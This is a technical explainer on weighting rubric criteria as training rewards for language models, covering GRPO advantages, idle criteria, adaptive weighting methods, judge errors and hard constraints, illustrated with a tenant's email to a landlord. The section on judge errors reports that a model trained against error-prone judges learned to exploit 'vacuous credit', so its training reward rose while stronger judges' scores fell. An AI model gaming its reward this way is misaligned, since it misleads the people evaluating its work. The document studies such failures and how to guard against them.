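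Using separate weights for each group avoids most of this. In the example, group weights work better than the averaged coefficients as long as fewer than 44% of tenants end up in the wrong group. But each group needs its own data. If the developer can't tell in advance who belongs to a group that makes up 30% of tenants, getting 500 choices from that group means collecting about 1,700 in total. For a group of 2%, the total is 25,000, so small minorities would probably end up in a larger group whose weights don't suit them. Groups based on circumstances, such as expecting a dispute, seem safer than groups based on age or nationality, which can turn into stereotypes.

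Estimating separate weights for each user could give the best fit, especially for people with unusual priorities. But when there is little data, hierarchical Bayes pulls these people's estimates furthest from their true weights, so they benefit later than other users. A developer would also have to store a history for each user, and users may not like how the developer obtains it. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgments at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

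The last option is to let users set the weights. Participants found stating their preferences among the most acceptable methods, and a tenant with unusual priorities doesn't have to wait for the model to infer them. However, setting weights takes effort, and people's stated weights have the errors described earlier, such as ignoring how bad a failure would be. Choosing between "get the legal details right" and "keep it short" would be easier than setting four sliders. The model would also need training with many different weights, each included in the prompt and used to compute the reward. Otherwise, it might ignore the user's setting.

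Many tenants would never change the setting, so the developer would still have to choose a default. If the default used the averaged coefficients, the second group would get the email it wants without doing anything, but the first group, which is the majority, would have to ask for the right clause.

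## Do weights that measure importance make a good training reward?

Training responds only to differences between drafts, so a requirement can matter a lot to a tenant and still have no effect on training if the drafts don't differ on it. This is true even if the developer has measured the tenant's priorities perfectly and used them as weights in the rubric reward.

### When a weight has no effect

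GRPO compares each draft with the others in its group. A draft's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every word of a draft more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four drafts for the tenant who expects a dispute. This tenant's weights are 0.30 for the repair request, 0.45 for the clause, 0.10 for length and 0.15 for friendliness.

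| Draft | A: repair | B: clause | C: length | D: friendly | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | missed | met | met | 0.55 | +1.39 |
| 2 | met | missed | missed | met | 0.45 | +0.28 |
| 3 | met | missed | met | missed | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| 4 | met | missed | missed | missed | 0.30 | −1.39 |

The clause has the largest weight and no influence on the advantages. Raising its weight to 0.90 and shrinking the others in proportion would lower all four rewards, but dividing by the standard deviation would bring back exactly the same advantages. The weight on the repair request is idle too. *CompoWorld* shows why by writing the advantage as a sum over criteria. With weights that add up to 1, it is

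$$\hat A_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-p_j)}{s}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is draft $i$'s mark on criterion $j$, $p_j$ is the share of the group that meets the criterion, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If every draft meets a criterion, or none does, then $c_{ij}=p_j$ for every draft and the criterion adds nothing.

A criterion is idle when every draft in a group passes it or every draft fails it. In a group of $G$ drafts, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is now the model's long-run pass rate. If 95% of drafts ask for the repair, 30% get the clause right, 80% keep to the length and 95% sound friendly, then the four requirements are idle in 66%, 6%, 17% and 66% of groups of eight, respectively.

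Idle criteria are common in real training. *RuACT* (2026) counted 122,768 pairs of a request and a criterion while training a small model on medical questions. No response met the criterion in 25% of the pairs, and every response met it in another 36%, so 61% were idle. Tyagi and colleagues found that about half of even the highest-weight criteria were idle. Sometimes all the responses in a group get equal rewards, which makes the whole group idle. This usually happens because the model has become good at the task. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of such groups.

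A weight that had no effect on training starts to matter as soon as one draft differs from the rest. In a group with three copies of Response 2 (the friendly draft with the wrong clause) and one of Response 1 (the cold draft with the right clause), Response 1 has an advantage of +1.73 with the tenant's weights and −1.73 with equal weights. Under equal weights, training therefore makes all of Response 1's words less likely, including the correct citation. *CriPO* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding scores for separate criteria into one reward, which can penalize a useful behavior because the rest of the response scored poorly.

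### Teaching a requirement the model never meets

If the model never meets a criterion, no weight on it will help. Sampling more responses helps only a little. When none of a model's first eight responses met a criterion, *RuACT* found that 64 further attempts produced a success for only 21% of such criteria. Adding the criterion to the prompt worked far better. In a test of 100 cases, it raised the share of responses that met the criterion from 1.1% to 91.3%, which shows that the model could do what the criterion required but rarely did so unprompted.

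RuACT therefore shows the missed criteria as a hint to a frozen copy of the model, then trains the ordinary model, which doesn't see the hint, to match the copy's word probabilities. It does this only when a response written with the hint scores higher overall than every ordinary response. When every response already meets a criterion, RuACT splits it into finer checks that share the original weight. For example, "friendly" could be split into a greeting by name and a word of thanks without gaining weight relative to the clause.

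On four medical and scientific benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% with ordinary GRPO, 57.3% with a version that only adjusted the weights, and 59.1% with RuACT. So most of RuACT's improvement came from changes that no set of weights could make. But the jump to 91.3% probably wouldn't carry over to the landlord email, because the tenant already asks for the right clause, and a model that still gets it wrong needs help finding it in the lease.

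### Separating importance from training pressure

Tyagi and colleagues argue that a fixed weight tries to do two jobs: describing what should matter in the final answer and deciding what the model should practice now. Their method, POW3R, keeps the human weights as the target and multiplies each one by a factor that depends on how much recent responses varied on the criterion:

$$\alpha_j=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}{\bar g}$$

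Here $\bar g$ is the weighted average of the same square root over the criterion's category. POW3R keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5 and moves it a fifth of the way toward its new value after each pass through the data. It also gives every category the same total weight.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) shifts the weights much further. It estimates how fully the model's better responses already satisfy each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by the square of the gap between that estimate and 1. The table shows the tenant's weights under both methods, with the four requirements treated as one category and the better drafts assumed to have the same pass rates as the rest.

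| | A: repair | B: clause | C: length | D: friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95% | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Importance | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| POW3R, once the factors settle | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Focal Reward | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

POW3R adjusts the tenant's priorities, while Focal Reward puts nearly everything on the clause until the model improves.

Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on HealthBench and on 10,000 tasks involving images, with three small models for each and three training runs per setting. On HealthBench, training with the original weights raised scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, and POW3R raised them by 3.7 to 4.7. Some of that difference comes from balancing the categories. The changing factors added 0.8 to 2.2 points on HealthBench and 0.9 to 1.2 on the image tasks beyond balancing alone. These gains are modest, but the tests used the original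 human weights, so models trained on adjusted weights did better by the original weights than models trained on them. This strongly supports treating the target and the training reward as separate.

Focal Reward's results support the same conclusion. On six benchmarks and with three models, it beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. The gain came from continually updating the weights. When Huang and colleagues computed the adjusted weights once and froze them, one model averaged 46.0 on four benchmarks, no better than the 46.1 it reached with equal weights. Updating the weights throughout training raised its average to 48.6.

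Focal Reward was also started from two sets of weights, equal ones and ones that GPT-4o had assigned. The choice changed the average score by between −0.4 and +1.0 points, and after adjustment the two sets were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. These results don't show that importance hardly matters, because GPT-4o's weights had added little even without the adjustment. The similarity is also between averages over groups of criteria with similar room for improvement, which can hide large differences between individual criteria.

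Moving weight away from whatever the model does well is also risky, because that weight guards against later mistakes. Suppose every draft asks for the repair and gets the clause right, while half are too long and half are unfriendly. After six passes through the data, POW3R's published settings would give length and friendliness together slightly more weight than the clause. If the model then started getting the clause wrong in some drafts, Response 2 would beat Response 1, against the tenant's wishes. The factor would recover as the failures continued, but until then training would encourage the mistake.

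*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) limits this risk by preserving the order of importance as weights change. Groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average gain weight, but a nice-to-have criterion can never outweigh a must-have one of the same kind. A developer could do the same for the tenant by requiring the clause to outweigh length and friendliness combined at every stage.

### Replacing points with a model of quality

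Yazdani and colleagues drop the points from the reward altogether. Their Rubric Response Theory treats criteria like exam questions. Each has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A response of overall quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$P_j=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the wording of the request and the criterion, and training keeps updating it. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains a response's full pattern of passes and fails, starting from the assumption that quality is normally distributed.

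This gives an awkward result for the tenant's two drafts. Suppose all four requirements discriminate equally, quality has a variance of 1 across drafts, and the difficulties match the pass rates above. The estimated quality is then −0.06 for Response 2 and −0.83 for Response 1. Response 1 scores much lower because it isn't friendly, and failing a requirement that 95% of drafts meet is strong evidence of a poor draft. The calculation doesn't use the tenant's priorities, so Response 2 would score higher even for a tenant preparing for court.

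The method assumes that all the criteria indicate one shared quality, which is reasonable for many medical or scientific questions. This assumption suits the landlord email less well, because the clause and the friendly tone compete for space. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version that allows for several qualities could handle explicit trade-offs.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO and 0.8 points higher than POW3R across four datasets. The gains were the same whether the test counted criteria equally or used their assigned points. But with two other models, the differences from GRPO were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each setting had only one training run. The method may prove more useful for reducing the amount of judging. When it judged only the most informative half of the criteria, its score was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO's.

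### When the judge gets it wrong

So far we have assumed that the judge's marks are correct. When a mark is wrong, a large weight can do harm because it magnifies the error just as it would magnify a correct mark.

Fan and Yoon studied a mistake they call vacuous credit, in which the judge passes a response that lacks what the criterion requires. In one example, the criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the judge gives credit to a response that only mentions that guidelines differ between regions. To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that had earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

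This could easily happen with the landlord email. A short, friendly draft might ask for repair by Friday and refer to "the terms of our lease" without naming a clause. Under the tenant's weights, it should score 0.55, below Response 1's 0.75. If the judge mistakenly gives it credit for citing the clause, it scores 1.00. In a group of these two drafts, that error reverses the sign of both advantages, and training pushes the model away from Response 1, which has the real citation.

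A larger weight on the clause would not fix this, because it would increase the clause's influence and the reward for mistaken passes in the same proportion. Suppose the judge passes every draft with the right clause and 82% of those without it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calculates a criterion's influence on the average reward by multiplying its weight by the gap between those pass rates. The clause's influence is therefore 0.45 × 0.18, or about 0.08, compared with 0.10 for a word limit that a program checks perfectly. So the tenant's most important requirement has less influence than the least important one, while each mistaken pass adds 0.45 to a draft's reward.

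Models learn to exploit such errors. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either of these judges, its training reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. MetaRubric therefore has the judge give three scores for each criterion and counts only the lowest. The scores cover whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria during training, which is important because a response can get credit for "mentions the lease" without saying anything useful about the lease, whatever the criterion's weight.

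MetaRubric improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO. It beat the best of the other training algorithms compared by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single run. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 2.6 on another.

A different approach is to trust the judge less where it seems unsure. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, ask the judge about each criterion in six different wordings and take the majority verdict. They then compare the amount of disagreement with the judge's errors on about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers they know. The weight before rescaling is

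$$\tilde w=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{N+1}$$

Here $s$ is the share of wordings that disagree with the majority, $s_i$ is the share that gave the wrong answer on known verdict $i$, and $N$ is the number of known verdicts. If all six wordings agree, $s$ is 0 and the weight is 1. If two disagree, $s$ is 1/3, and if $s_i$ is at least 1/3 for 15% of the known verdicts, the weight is about 0.15.

This conformal weighting beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.4 points, although some of the gain came from the majority vote. In training, it gave Qwen3-8B a 76.5% win rate on Arena-Hard, compared with 61.9% for equal weights. Asking six times also requires roughly six times as much judging.

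However, a judge can give the same verdict for every wording and still be wrong. If it wrongly credits "the terms of our lease" in all six wordings, that verdict gets full weight. The method's statistical guarantee limits how often a correct verdict gets a very low weight, but not how often a wrong verdict gets a high one. It also doesn't account for importance. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an anxious person asks for advice about an interview and prefers the warmer of two answers, but the judge wrongly credits the curt one with empathy. Ignoring the verdict on tone stops the curt answer from winning, but also discards the reason the person preferred the warmer one. A better judge of tone would solve the problem rather than just limit its effect.

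### Requirements that cannot be traded

Even with perfect grading, a weighted sum may be the wrong formula. If the tenant is about to go to court, an email with the wrong clause may be useless, however friendly it is. The best-known alternative is to treat some requirements as conditions that the response must meet.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divide the requirements of each instruction into primary and secondary ones in *CFBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese instructions with an average of 4.2 constraints each. A response that misses any primary requirement fails. Otherwise its score is $0.5+0.5A$, where $A$ is its average on the secondary requirements, and it passes if the score is above 0.8. They based this threshold on user feedback. On a sample of one small model's responses, the verdicts agreed well with those of three experts, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is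 perfect agreement.

For the tenant in a dispute, the repair request and the clause would be primary.

| Draft | Weighted sum | CFBench score | CFBench verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | pass |
| Too long, otherwise right | 0.90 | 0.75 | fail |
| Response 1: right clause, long and cold | 0.75 | 0.50 | fail |
| No repair request, otherwise right | 0.70 | 0 | fail |
| Response 2: wrong clause, short and friendly | 0.55 | 0 | fail |

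The rule prevents the draft without a repair request from getting a fairly good score of 0.70. But it is harsh when there are only two secondary requirements, because a response that misses either one fails. With three, a response could miss one and still pass.

The verdict suits a benchmark better than a training reward. Even with the score as the reward, a model that asks for the repair in 95% of drafts but gets the clause right in only 5% would usually learn nothing from a group of eight drafts. If the two are independent, all eight would score zero 68% of the time, and the model would not even learn to be brief or friendly. A weighted sum would still reward brevity and friendliness.

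Strict rules have mostly worked poorly as training rewards. Tyagi and colleagues tried an all-or-nothing reward, which left all six models within 0.2 points of their starting scores. Huang and colleagues tested one rule that let hard requirements veto a response and another based on the worst criterion. Both improved the models but averaged about 3 to 4 points below equal weights. Their benchmarks mostly measure general quality, though, so they may understate the value of a veto for tasks where one mistake ruins the response.

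A compromise is to cap the reward for a draft that misses a primary requirement instead of setting it to zero. Such a draft could score up to 0.4, depending on how many secondary requirements it meets, while any draft that meets both primary requirements would score at least 0.5. Response 1 would then get 0.5 and Response 2 would get 0.4. Meeting secondary requirements could never make up for getting the clause wrong, but short and friendly drafts would still score higher than long and cold ones while the model was learning to get the clause right.

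Any such condition needs reliable grading, because a grader that gave vacuous credit for the clause would lift a useless draft above the cap. The condition also depends on the user. The tenant who has tea with the landlord might happily send an email with the wrong clause, so the clause would be secondary for them. Someone still has to find out which kind of tenant is asking, although sorting requirements into two groups takes less information than measuring exact weights.

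### What importance weights are still for

If a developer separately sets how strongly training pushes on each requirement, importance weights no longer need to match the numbers in the reward at every step, but they are still the standard for judging whether training worked. Without them, Tyagi and colleagues could have shown that POW3R changed their models, but not that it improved them by the measure people had chosen.

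The weights also help decide which criteria to give the model feedback on. *RISE-RL* (2026) chooses them by multiplying each criterion's weight by the number of responses that missed it. Suppose all eight drafts are unfriendly and five have the wrong clause. With equal weights, friendliness comes first because it scores 2.0 and the clause scores 1.25. With the tenant's weights, the clause comes first, with 2.25 to friendliness's 1.2. RuACT likewise prioritizes the missed criteria with the largest weights.

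Importance weights are most useful for settling conflicts between requirements. Variation between drafts shows where the model has something to learn, but not whether the tenant would rather have the right clause or a short, friendly email. Pass rates, difficulty and the judge's confidence can't show this either.

How accurately a developer needs to know the weights depends on what they are used for. A rough ranking is often enough to choose what to teach next, and limits like MetaRubric's require only an order of importance. Comparing two finished models takes more precision. If one tends to write Response 1 and the other Response 2, which model is better for this tenant depends on whether the clause outweighs length and friendliness combined.
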